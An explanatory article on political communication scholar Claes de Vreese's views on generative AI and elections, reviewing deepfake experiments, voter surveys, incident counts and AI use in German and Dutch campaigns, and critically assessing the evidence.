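# Claes de Vreese on generative AI, elections and democratic risk

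## Who Claes de Vreese is and what he said about the 2024 elections

Claes Holger de Vreese is a Danish scholar of political communication, the field that studies how media, politicians and citizens influence one another. Since 2021 he has been University Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at the University of Amsterdam, where he also holds the chair in political communication. He co-directs the AI, Media & Democracy Lab and AlgoSoc, a ten-year Dutch research programme on public values in the algorithmic society, according to *dr. Claes Holger de Vreese*, his profile page at the Center for Politics and Communication, which he founded. He also heads the Digital Democracy Centre at the University of Southern Denmark. He has advised bodies including the Danish and Dutch governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament, according to Kongpetsak (2026) in *SDU professor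 receives prestigious Dutch award for research on AI and democracy*. He sits on the executive board of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-supported network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy specialists working on disinformation. In 2026 the Dutch Research Council awarded him the 1.5-million-euro Stevin Prize, the highest Dutch award for putting research to use in society. He is the first University of Amsterdam researcher to win it.

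Since late 2023, de Vreese has commented regularly on generative AI in elections. He warned about it early without predicting that it would decide a vote, and after the 2024 elections he did not say the danger had passed.

### The terms, and the fears for 2024

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Synthetic content is anything such a system has made, wholly or partly, whether or not it misleads. A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, stress how quickly and in what quantity people can now make realistic synthetic content. Realistic fakes are not new, since forgers have long been able to doctor photographs.

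Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to mislead. Misinformation is also false, but the person passing it on believes it. Philile Ntombela, a researcher at the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, made this distinction at a conference session whose transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #170 2024 Year of All Elections* (2024). The same clip can be both if its maker knows it is fake but someone who forwards it believes it is real.

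Almost 2 billion people in more than 70 countries were eligible to vote in 2024, according to Farooq and de Vreese in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections*. Generative AI tools had only just reached the public, and Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, described the American election as the first with wide public access to them. The World Economic Forum had ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year, according to the Munich Security Conference. The conference's own polling in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa showed public fear of AI and of hostile disinformation campaigns rising steeply. Most of the rules that might have restrained campaigns were still being developed.

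### The warning of November 2023

In *A wave of generative AI disinformation?*, a forecast published on EDMO's blog on 27 November 2023, de Vreese argued that earlier generations of AI had been "largely inconsequential" for news and politics, but that language models and image and sound generators had changed that. They let people produce inauthentic content in bulk, some of it false. He expected tools for detecting such content to improve, but thought the tools for making it would probably improve faster. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user of a platform sees, could then spread the content further. His early examples were an AI-generated advertisement against Joe Biden on the day Biden announced his re-election bid, and manipulated audio and video in the Slovak and Polish campaigns of 2023.

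De Vreese warned that "we are largely unprepared for this wave", right after listing things researchers already understood well, including fact-checking, literacy training and inoculation (warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it). Much of what he found lacking was research capacity. He asked for funding and looked to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which was to give researchers access to platform data from 2024.

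He was more careful about effects on voters. He cited a 2021 experiment in which a deepfake of a politician worsened viewers' attitudes toward that politician, and a 2022 study that found deepfakes no more credible in themselves than disinformation in text or still images. Research, he wrote, was divided. In the article he therefore predicted fairly confidently that there would be far more synthetic content and that it would feed disinformation, but he did not predict who would win because of it. Much of the later argument over whether the fears for 2024 came true does not distinguish between the supply of synthetic content and its effect on election results.

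He also thought debates about regulation might dwell on AI as a threat and give too little attention to building systems that serve public values.

### Spring 2024: against the wait for a smoking gun

De Vreese gave the opening speech at EDMO's annual conference, held in Brussels on 13 and 14 May 2024, when several large electorates had voted or were voting. According to the organisers' short summary, which is in their own words (EDMO, 2024), he said that democracies had not collapsed under AI-driven disinformation, although incidents in Indonesia and India showed what it could do. He cautioned against sensationalising AI's power to overturn results. He was more worried about two subtler risks, disinformation tailored to vulnerable groups and AI-assisted political messaging that citizens might not recognise as such.

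The subtler kind is worth taking seriously because it is harder to rebut. A viral deepfake is public, so journalists and the victim can answer it within hours. Messages written for a few thousand people each may never reach anyone with a reason to check them. If they do shift votes, there is no single moment an observer could point to, so they are also harder to study. The claim is therefore plausible, but a speech is not enough to prove it.

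De Vreese then chaired a panel on AI as a contributor to disinformation. On the panel, Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School warned against a narrow focus on fake news, and Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics wanted regulators to put social media platforms and their recommender systems first. EDMO records these as the panellists' own positions.

Three weeks later, with voting for the European Parliament under way, de Vreese made the point in an article with the Amsterdam law scholar Natali Helberger. *Caught between grand ambitions and small print* (Helberger and de Vreese, 2024) opens with headlines announcing that deepfakes threatened to upend elections and that nobody could stop them. They called these headlines alarmist. They wrote that everyone was waiting for a "smoking AI gun", an AI-generated video that goes viral in the last 24 hours of a campaign and flips the result. Attention "still needs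 to be on this kind of effect", they wrote, but generative AI could affect many more aspects of an election. Most of the article concerns whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would make the use of generative AI in campaigns safer.

The November article had concentrated on false content and mentioned targeted advertising in passing. The focus had since widened to the campaign as a whole, including uses of AI that involve no falsehood.

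### November 2024: "changed election campaigns forever"

Four days before the American presidential election, de Vreese gave an interview to Folia, the University of Amsterdam's news magazine. Meijerink (2024), in *AI in US elections*, quotes him as saying that AI "has changed election campaigns forever", but that the outcome of the vote "will not be a smoking gun for AI influence". Campaign teams were using AI to write emails and posts, and chatbots could now hold a phone conversation with a voter, but he thought direct influence on the outcome was "too high a bar for AI" for the time being.

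Not everything in the interview fits that summary. De Vreese also thought that Donald Trump's posts of images showing Taylor Swift and her fans as his supporters could help Trump quite a bit, since many people would fall for them. He admitted that "we just don't know" how much of the material coming out of Kamala Harris's campaign was written by AI. Meijerink writes in the introduction that the result partly depends on how the candidates used AI, which is a stronger claim than anything de Vreese is quoted as saying.

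On 25 November, EDMO's expert group on generative AI and disinformation, which de Vreese chaired with his Amsterdam colleague Aqsa Farooq, held an online panel with the AI, Media and Democracy Lab. The chairs asked whether AI was a genuine threat to democracy or people were overestimating its influence. They later wrote the report on the panel, so readers can easily mistakenly attribute their guests' statements to them.

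The three speakers agreed that generative AI is less a new danger than an amplifier of existing problems, such as polarisation and declining trust in institutions. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council thought fear of deepfakes had drawn attention from the growing use of language models to analyse voter data and target messages. He regarded watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it, as a temporary measure and digital literacy as the lasting one. Mato Brautović of the University of Dubrovnik said deepfakes of prominent politicians in Croatia's parliamentary elections were mostly poor and easy for informed users to spot. He was more troubled that platforms had not labelled them, and he wanted stronger duties on developers. Taberez Neyazi of the National University of Singapore reported fabricated statements by politicians in India, with an uncertain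 effect on voting, but also politicians who cloned their own voices to address voters in their native languages.

Farooq and de Vreese's own conclusions are broader. They write that misuse of generative AI in disinformation campaigns is a serious threat, but that the technology is "not inherently harmful". They say it can strengthen democratic engagement, citing the voice cloning in India and a chatbot in Belarus that told voters about opposition parties without putting activists at risk. They call for robust regulation, better digital literacy and international collaboration. Their last line describes AI as "shaping the future of democracy itself". That claim goes well beyond what one evening's discussion of three regions can support, and nothing in the speakers' accounts showed that AI affected an election result.

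The next evening de Vreese lectured at the press club in Bremen. *The AI Effect* (2024), the announcement by ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's media research centre, includes an abstract that places generative AI among the new players in public debate, which media and other intermediaries have long dominated. The abstract calls the impact "huge but still largely unknown". Nobody can judge the size of an unknown effect, so the phrase makes more sense as a remark about how quickly AI had entered public debate than about votes. The abstract was also written before the lecture, so it is weak evidence of what de Vreese told his audience.

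### December 2024: relief and high alert

De Vreese's best-known line is "I think we are somewhere between relief and high alert." He said it on 15 December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, in a session on whether democracy had survived the year of all elections. He was the last speaker, the session had overrun, and he dropped his slides and gave only this main message. The wording is secure, since it appears in both Digital Watch's machine-made transcript and the Forum's own live captions, in IGF's *2024 year of all elections Did democracy survive* (2024).

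De Vreese was relieved that the "true and genuine fears" of overturned elections had not come true. He said it would be hard to identify any AI-generated material that had flipped an election in its last days. His concern rested on a second claim, that generative AI had played a role in every election in the world in 2024. Six weeks earlier, in the Folia interview, he had said that there were "almost no elections" without AI. Supporting the stronger claim would require checking each of the 70-odd countries, and he skipped the slides containing the evidence he referred to. It is safer to read him as meaning that AI use had become normal in campaigns.

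Earlier in the same session, Giovanni Zagni of EDMO explained that on 6 December Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing foreign interference and irregularities in the campaign. De Vreese was pressed for time and did not discuss the case, so it is unclear how he would have accounted for it.

De Vreese said that the catastrophe "a lot of observers" had predicted did not come. His own 2023 article had instead predicted a wave of disinformation. The absence of a flipped election neither confirms nor refutes that prediction, which can only be tested by counting what circulated.

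For 2025 he wanted researchers to look beyond voter persuasion to what he called the "entire ecosystem of elections": fundraising, mobilisation, disinformation about opponents, and material that feeds conflicts and emotions already present in a society. The last item is close to the November panel's amplifier argument, but here he was speaking for himself.

### From a wave to something that creeps

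He kept to this position after the election year. In spring 2025 he told Dutch teachers that campaigns had used more AI in 2024 but that researchers had found its influence on results hard to prove, according to ProDemos' *Verslag lezing Claes de Vreese Docentenavond 2025* (2025). He also gave a hopeful example, a Swedish chatbot trained only on election manifestos, and argued for regulation and collective agreements because individuals could not solve the problem alone.

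An effect can be "hard to prove" because it is small or because nobody has the means to measure it, and de Vreese seems to believe some of both. In *Prize recipient 2025* (2025), the Carlsberg Foundation's profile of him for a Danish research award he received that September, he called it "a tragedy how poor the data are" on how people use AI and social media. The first lesson he drew from his career was that "small and modest effects of communication can be meaningful and consequential". He said that a particular message often doesn't change large groups but does change some individuals, and that the same information can work differently in another setting. He added that sweeping statements about big tech and persuasion often hide a more nuanced picture.

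A sceptic could object that if small effects count and the data are too poor to rule them out, an uneventful election is never quite reassuring, so the high alert is difficult to end. The objection has some force. But researchers can test the view in particular groups and contexts, and a run of well-measured studies that found nothing there would count against it. De Vreese was also not alone in staying worried. *Don't Panic Yet*, a study from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the World Economic Forum's risk report for 2025 again listed harmful outcomes of AI among the potentially severe dangers of the next two years, alongside misinformation and disinformation.

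On 3 October 2026, four days before the Stevin Prize ceremony, de Vreese was due to lecture to alumni in Amsterdam and then take questions from the journalist Fleur Launspach. According to the advance notice in the University of Amsterdam's *Alumni Week* (2026), he would discuss how AI is "creeping" into democratic processes and institutions and what choices are needed now to protect democratic values. In 2023 he had written of a wave, which people can see coming and which arrives at a particular moment. "Creeping" fits the slower influence he had been describing since May 2024. His subject had also broadened, with elections now one topic in a lecture entitled "What if we regain control over big tech?"

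## Experiments and surveys on how citizens respond to AI-made political content

De Vreese's caution about effects on voters is based on a small number of experiments and surveys, some of which he helped to run. Most measure people's opinions or judgments, often minutes after a single exposure, so the results may not carry over to how people vote.

### A deepfake made in Amsterdam

The oldest study is *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020), which de Vreese co-wrote with Helberger and three others and cited in his 2023 article. The team ran the experiment in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to test whether a fake clip of a politician harms him and his party, and whether microtargeting adds to the harm. Microtargeting uses data about people to aim a message at those most likely to respond to it.

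The researchers made the fake video themselves, using about 25 hours of public footage of a leading politician of the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats. They trained one model to imitate his voice and another to fit his lips to new words. In the resulting five-second video, he seems to joke on television about Christ's crucifixion. The joke should offend Christian voters most because it comes from a Christian politician. About half of the 278 Dutch participants were Christians and the rest had no religion. Some watched the fake and others watched the original clip. Everyone then rated the politician on nine traits, such as honesty and competence, and gave the party a score from 0 to 10.

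People who saw the fake clip rated the politician 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the real one. The difference, about a third of a standard deviation, is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The party's scores (4.46 and 4.76) differed by a similar amount, but that difference could be due to chance. Since Dutch parties win seats in proportion to their votes, a clip that damages opinion of a politician but not of his party may not lose the party many seats.

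The deepfake did not have the expected effect on Christians as a whole, who rated the politician about the same whichever clip they saw. Ratings clearly dropped among people without a religion, whom the joke was not aimed at. The team then narrowed the target group to Christians who prayed at least weekly and had voted CDA in the past five years. In that group, the deepfake lowered ratings of both the politician (4.72 against 5.43) and the party (6.07 against 7.30). Dobber and colleagues concluded that microtargeting can amplify a deepfake's effect, though for far fewer people than they had expected.

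This conclusion rests on 24 people, 14 who saw the fake and 10 who did not. The reported p-value for the politician, .04, comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test of the same figures gives about .08. CDA voters as a whole rated him almost identically in both conditions, so the remaining, mostly less devout CDA voters must have rated him higher after the fake than after the real clip. The authors attribute the response of the party's voters to motivated reasoning, the habit of explaining away bad news about one's own side, but with groups this small, chance would explain it just as well.

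Farooq and de Vreese write in their 2025 journal introduction that Wack and Parry later found some evidence in South Africa that targeting has an effect. A deepfake message supporting Cape independence affected Black participants more strongly when the synthetic speaker was Black.

In 2019, only 12 participants said the clip looked manipulated, although the researchers themselves compared its mouth movements to a ventriloquist's dummy. That result is probably out of date, because three quarters of those who saw the clip had never heard of deepfakes and people have heard of them now. But knowing about deepfakes may not be much protection. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three Amsterdam colleagues, not including de Vreese, followed participants in the United States and the Netherlands over three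 waves. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, the deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they depicted, and standard fact-checks did not fully undo the damage.

### Judging images, with a detector at hand

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, tested whether 292 people in the United Kingdom could recognise AI-generated images. Each participant saw ten images, five of them AI-generated, for ten seconds each. The images had circulated online as disinformation or resembled images that had. Their realism and emotional content varied by group. Participants said whether AI had made each image and how confident they were.

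Participants answered "AI-generated" 67 per cent of the time in the less realistic groups and 54 per cent of the time in the more realistic groups. People were significantly more likely to take AI-made images for authentic when the images were more realistic. Realism also made them slightly less confident, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Emotion made no measurable difference, although the researchers had expected it to make people more gullible. They suspect that an emotional image has less effect without the post or story that normally comes with it.

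Participants judged only whether AI had made a picture, not whether it was disinformation. The genuine photographs in the set were also disinformation, so a participant could correctly answer that AI had not made a picture and still believe the false story it illustrated.

After each answer, participants saw the result from an AI detection tool, Hive Moderation, and could change their answer. They changed it more often for realistic images (41 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for other images) and when they had been less confident. Younger people and those with a favourable view of AI were also more likely to switch. Farooq and de Vreese take this as a sign that people rely on a machine when they are uncertain.

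Part of the pattern may reflect how often people's first answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen images on which the tool was always right, so its verdict contradicted only people who had answered wrongly. Realistic AI images fooled more people, which gave more of them a reason to switch. The statistical model did not account for whether the first answer was wrong, so it cannot distinguish greater trust in the tool from more frequent initial mistakes.

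The experiment also does not show what people do when a detector errs, as its authors acknowledge. In a campaign, such errors could matter more than correct detection. A detector that passes a fake as genuine makes it more credible, while one that flags a genuine recording as synthetic strengthens the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made.

### What voters believed they had met in 2024

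Two surveys examined the subject outside the laboratory, in the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Both covered Germany, the Netherlands and Poland and measured perceived exposure, meaning what respondents believe they have seen.

For *Generative AI Generating Concerns* (2025), Farooq, van den Hoogen and two colleagues, including de Vreese, surveyed 2,929 citizens in three waves over the election period. People who reported seeing more AI-generated election content, including disinformation, were more worried about how AI might affect the integrity of the election. Reported exposure to AI content in general was associated with a better opinion of how fairly the election was run and more satisfaction with democracy at EU level, while reported exposure to AI disinformation was associated with a slightly worse opinion of both.

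The paper describes these links as influences. Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps establish what came first, but it does not rule out every other explanation. Someone who follows politics closely may notice more AI content and think better of European democracy, without one causing the other.

Reports of AI disinformation peaked just before the vote, which Farooq and colleagues take as a hint that its makers timed it deliberately. They may be right, but voters also pay more attention to politics in the last days of a campaign and would probably report more content of every kind.

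Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in the same three countries after the election, and asked about the form of the content and the kind of threat it posed. Respondents often believed they had encountered AI-generated text and disinformation aimed at politicians. They worried most about video, perhaps because deepfakes had become the standard example of the danger, but it was not the form they most often thought they had encountered.

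Respondents also accepted politicians' use of generative AI to create disinformation when it concerned an issue they cared about and matched their existing beliefs. This is arguably the most troubling finding of the two surveys. People who place hope in fact-checking often assume that voters will object once they learn that a politician has deceived them, but some voters may not object if the deception favours their side. Still, it is easier to tolerate deception in a questionnaire than to defend it to other people, and the survey did not observe how people treated an actual politician who was caught.

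Perceived exposure is a poor measure of real exposure because people have to recognise synthetic content before they can report it. The British experiment suggests they often fail to recognise it, and more often when the image is realistic. Suppose 5 of every 100 political posts a voter sees are AI-made, and she notices 3 of them but wrongly suspects 10 of the other 95. She would report seeing 13 AI-made posts, be wrong about 10 of them, and miss 2 that were probably the most convincing. Her total would also rise if news reports made her more suspicious, even if her feed stayed the same.

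An effect on votes would take even more steps, since a voter would have to see the content, believe it, change her mind because of it and then vote differently. The reported results of both surveys cover opinions about AI, elections and democracy, not these later steps. They do show how safe people feel an election is, which matters somewhat in itself because losers have to accept results. To find out what content actually circulated, researchers have to count it in the campaigns themselves.

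### When a warning makes people doubt true news

If suspicion raises perceived exposure, warnings about AI may have drawbacks. Two experiments examine this possibility. Both appeared in a 2025 special section of the *International Journal of Communication* that Farooq and de Vreese edited, but de Vreese co-wrote neither.

In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) had expected that people who read about AI's power to deceive would become unsure what was true and turn to journalists as professionals who check their facts. In June 2023 they gave 658 Dutch adults one of six short articles laid out like the news site Nu.nl. Five were about generative AI: one was neutral, one was alarmist, one covered potential losses, one covered potential gains, and one put the threat in perspective. The sixth, about older workers, served as the comparison.

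Compared with readers of the piece on older workers, readers of the alarmist article rated their trust in journalism 0.44 points lower, and readers of the article on losses rated it 0.35 points lower. Average trust across the sample was 4.85. Readers did not become measurably less certain about which news images were real. They were no more cynical about the media, and their plans to follow or pay for news did not change.

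The alarmist article lowered trust relative to an article about the labour market, but the five groups that read about AI did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the gloomy tone caused the drop, since the subject of AI might have caused some of it. The result for the article on losses (p = .03) would also not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. The proposed mechanism requires readers to become less certain, and they did not. Dobber and colleagues suggest that suspicion spread to all information, including journalism. Readers may equally have disliked an alarmist news article and rated journalism lower for publishing it.

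A field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* partly supports the original hope. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, reports that AI misinformation lowered trust in the media overall but could increase people's engagement with outlets they already trusted. Price writes for a publishers' trade body, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Both results can be true, since a reader may trust the media less in general but engage more with one newspaper.

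The second experiment in the special section, reported in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), tested a warning video. In November 2023, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute film on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake report of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a similar film about making art, and the third saw no film. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four fabricated with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

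People who had seen the disinformation film called more items fake than people who had seen nothing. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times as high, a difference of roughly four percentage points, or about one extra "fake" verdict for every three people. The researchers found no sign that the increase differed between false and genuine items. Viewers became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, which participants in general could barely do.

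The evidence for even this small effect is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Exposure to Information About Generative AI Decreases Believability of News", suggests. The significant result comes from an analysis that treated more than 7,000 answers as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person for the tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .117). The effect of the film about political disinformation also did not differ significantly from that of the art film. Farooq and de Vreese nevertheless write in their introduction that the disinformation film was more effective at inducing scepticism, which the data do not support.

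Even a little added suspicion may do harm when most of the news people see is true. Half of the items in the experiment were false, but Dobber and colleagues cite estimates that disinformation makes up 1 to 6 per cent of what people in the United States and Europe consume. If 5 items in 100 are false and suspicion rises equally for all of them, people will wrongly doubt roughly 19 more true items for every extra false one they catch.

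The two experiments thus give limited support to a case against alarmist communication. They are better evidence about generic warnings that offer no practical help. The narrator of the Canadian film spoke in a neutral, calm voice, so alarm was not the problem there. The film also gave no tips on recognising a fake, so it is a weak test of literacy training, which may do better. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that inoculation improved people's judgement of both accurate and false information. Dobber and colleagues object that the studies in it dealt with particular claims, and that general warnings might still spread doubt.

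In Wack and Parry's South African experiment, AI literacy was a better predictor of who could identify a deepfake than general digital skills were. But when the synthetic speaker shared a characteristic such as ethnicity with the viewer, people with more AI literacy were less likely to spot the deepfake.

Farooq and de Vreese suggest drawing attention to journalism's role in protecting citizens, but do not ask journalists to stop covering the threat. This is sensible advice, though neither experiment tested it. De Vreese's own warning of a wave in 2023 included a list of known remedies, unlike the Canadian film. Both experiments date from 2023, when the tools were new to most people, and both measured the effect of one article or film immediately afterwards. They therefore don't show whether the effects of hundreds of warnings add up or whether people stop listening.

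### Persuasion by chatbot

Most work so far treats AI as a producer of content that people view. Commentators who found the 2024 elections reassuring largely treated it the same way. *Don't Panic Yet*, whose title reflects that mood, compared forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024. But AI systems can also argue with voters, and chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments.

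De Vreese had mentioned such conversations before the American election, though he doubted that AI would decide the result. If few voters had them in 2024, the fact that AI didn't flip an election that year is weak evidence about what would happen once many voters do.

The calm of the 2024 elections therefore remains decent evidence about fake videos and mass-produced posts, but weak evidence about persuasive chatbots. How much this difference matters depends on how many voters choose to ask chatbots about politics, so a Dutch survey on chatbot voting advice is relevant beyond the Netherlands.

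## What was observed in campaigns and chatbots in 2024 and 2025

Campaigns in many countries used generative AI in 2024, often for routine work. In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) write that campaigns adopted it as an everyday tool because it was so widely available, though it was perhaps not a "game changing technology" that swung elections on its own. Their examples include Imran Khan's campaign in Pakistan, which cloned his voice so that he could address supporters from detention, and campaigns in India that translated speeches live.

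### Counting cases in 2024

The broadest count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. In IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), Trauthig, Valenzuela and Howard analysed 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. They found incidents in 40 of the 50 countries and classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful. According to IPIE's press release (2025), candidates and parties were behind a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. This count does not fully support de Vreese's claim that generative AI played a role in every election of 2024, although countries with no reported incidents may have had unreported ones.

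The researchers collected the incidents from media reports. Journalists are much more likely to write about a deepfake scandal than about a party translating its leaflets with a chatbot, so harmful uses probably make up a larger share of the database than of actual campaigning. "Harmful" also describes the role an incident appeared to play, not a measured change in opinions or votes. Farooq and de Vreese cite the figure as cases "described as having a negative impact on elections", which could be misread as a finding about election results. IPIE says that the impact on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

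One incident may be a clip that a few hundred people saw, and another may have reached millions. Even a widely seen fake may not change the result. Around the Irish presidential election of October 2025, a doctored video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which is close to the "smoking AI gun" that Helberger and de Vreese had described. According to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*, she won anyway. A count of incidents would record the video as one harmful case. She may still have lost votes because of it, but nobody can know how the vote would have gone without it.

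The totals also depend on where researchers look. Two researchers who checked posts directly found 945 with AI-made visuals in a single German campaign over four weeks, more than four times IPIE's total for 50 countries. IPIE counted incidents rather than posts, but the gap suggests that most AI use is never reported in the news.

### The German campaign, post by post

Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, collected 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts from 37 parties before the federal election of 23 February 2025. Software called Sightengine used textures, colours and composition to estimate the probability that AI had made each image or video still. Trained coders then reviewed anything that scored 0.1 or more, and could also consult captions, comments, platform labels and image searches before deciding whether AI had made it.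 Kruschinski and Votta also worked on the Council of Europe study, which draws on this monitoring.

In a test on 2,115 images, the software missed about 18 per cent of the AI-made ones at that threshold. If it missed the same share in the campaign, the true total would be about 1,150 posts instead of 945. Slogans and logos on a picture, which are common in campaign images, make detection harder. The method also covers only visuals, so it does not count speeches or captions written by ChatGPT.

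The 945 posts were 1.4 per cent of the total. About 13 per cent of them carried a label saying that AI had made them, which leaves about 820 without one. The parties differed widely:

| Party group | Posts with AI visuals | Share of the group's posts | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major parties without the AfD | 267 | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| AfD | 497 | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Minor parties | 181 | 9.2% | 4.4% |
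| All parties | 945 | 1.4% | about 13% |

The far-right AfD (Alternative for Germany) published about a tenth of all posts but more than half of those with AI visuals. Several mainstream parties had signed an agreement to label such content. As a group, the mainstream parties labelled their AI visuals much more often than the AfD did, but still left nearly two thirds unlabelled.

Kruschinski and Votta see the high rate among minor parties as evidence that cheap tools help poorer parties produce professional-looking material. Their figures support this for only a few parties, since three of the 29 minor parties made 164 of the 181 posts and 22 made none. The explanation does not fit the AfD, which has substantial resources. Kruschinski and Votta acknowledge that its heavy use also reflects a strategic choice.

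About 70 per cent of the AI posts looked photographic, and most showed ordinary citizens, not politicians. EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes a video in which the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, asks "Do you remember how beautiful Germany once was?" over AI-generated scenes that include a happy toddler and a young woman walking home safely at night. Fact-checkers can do little with such a video because it makes no precise claim to refute. With a label, viewers would at least know that the Germany it shows is invented.

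Posts with AI visuals received about 34 per cent more likes, comments and other reactions than posts without them, and the advantage was about the same for large and small parties. This does not show that AI caused the extra reactions, because the analysis controlled for differences between parties and platforms but not for topic, tone or the size of individual accounts. The same gap could appear if a party's most popular candidates used AI more often, or if the party used AI mainly for angry posts about immigration.

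### A fake arrest in the Netherlands

Votta's team used the same method in the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, as part of the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO), a group of five research and civil society organisations. The team covered four platforms and added commentators, influencers and meme pages to the parties and candidates it studied. According to HEIO's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026), the team found AI visuals in 845 of more than 65,000 posts, or 1.3 per cent. Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) produced the most AI visuals.

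Thirty-two per cent of the AI posts carried a label, so about 575 did not. Platforms added most of the labels, whereas in Germany the parties did. Helberger and colleagues regard this as a significant change in how platforms behave, but it is too early to call it lasting progress. In the first ten days of monitoring the Dutch municipal campaign of March 2026, the team found 192 posts with AI visuals, about 90 per cent of them unlabelled, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026). The three campaigns involved different accounts and platforms, so the rates do not show a trend.

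On Facebook, the typical Dutch AI post received about 23 times as much engagement as the typical post without AI. On TikTok, posts without AI received more engagement, and on Instagram and X there was no significant difference. One page, "Wij doen GEEN aangifte tegen Geert Wilders" ("We will not press charges against Geert Wilders"), probably accounts for much of the Facebook figure. It published AI images attacking migrants, minorities and politicians, sometimes dozens a day. HEIO counted 74 million views for the page between June and October 2025 and found that it drew the most engagement of any political page in the country.

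On 24 July the page carried a fake photograph of Frans Timmermans, leader of the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, in handcuffs between two policemen. More than 800 people liked it, and at least ten responses were death threats, according to DutchNews.nl's *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that two PVV members of parliament, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, were secretly running the page, which went offline soon after the newspaper's journalists approached them. Timmermans's party went to the police. Wilders, who had earlier used material from the page, apologised to Timmermans.

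Boon had told parliament in December 2024 that he had nothing to do with the page. The board that investigates complaints about Dutch MPs received sixteen complaints about him, and he did not answer its questions (College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer, 2026).

This harm would not appear in the vote count, because it can occur even if nobody changes their vote. A threatened politician may need protection or avoid meeting voters, and other people may decide not to stand for office. Nor does anyone have to believe the picture is real. A person who already hates Timmermans can enjoy the fantasy of his arrest and add a threat underneath. It is harder to say how much the image itself contributed, because Timmermans was a frequent target on the page and some of those commenters might have threatened him under any post about him.

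Image monitoring misses some uses of AI. During the same period, an AI-generated protest song against centres for asylum seekers reached second place in Spotify's Dutch Top 50, and more than 2,500 TikTok videos used it.

### Real evidence that politicians can call fake

Politicians can benefit from deepfakes without making any, because voters who know that AI can fake a recording may doubt a genuine one. Helberger and colleagues warn about this effect, known as the liar's dividend, but do not measure it.

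In a related case, Donald Trump claimed in August 2024 that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" the crowd in a photograph of one of her rallies. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) explains that the claim was false. Trump was belittling a rival's support rather than escaping a scandal of his own, but he drew on the same doubt. Reporters could check his claim because many people had seen and photographed the crowd. A secret recording of a private conversation is harder to verify, so a false denial is probably more useful there.

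Counts of synthetic content don't include cases of the liar's dividend, in which someone dismisses real material as fake. Such cases could therefore become more common even while the share of AI posts stays near 1 per cent, particularly if general warnings about AI make people doubt true news as well.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Online voting advice applications, such as the well-established Dutch tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas, compare a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties. Helberger and colleagues write that by 2025 people were using chatbots as an alternative, and that any limits companies had placed on requests for voting advice in 2024 were gone.

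Just before the Dutch election, de Vreese and three co-authors published *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025), a post about a survey by AlgoSoc, the research programme he co-directs. Of 1,220 Dutch citizens, 10 per cent said they were likely to ask ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13 per cent said they might, and 77 per cent thought it unlikely. The fuller version, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), adds that 17 per cent of people under 35 were likely to ask, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

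The post extrapolates this to roughly 1.8 million citizens, which is about a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. The figure for voters should be about 1.4 million, a tenth of the 13.6 million registered voters reported by International IDEA. The survey also measured what people expected to do, not what they did. Its question was broad, so someone who planned to ask about a party's views on housing would be counted along with someone who wanted to know whom to vote for.

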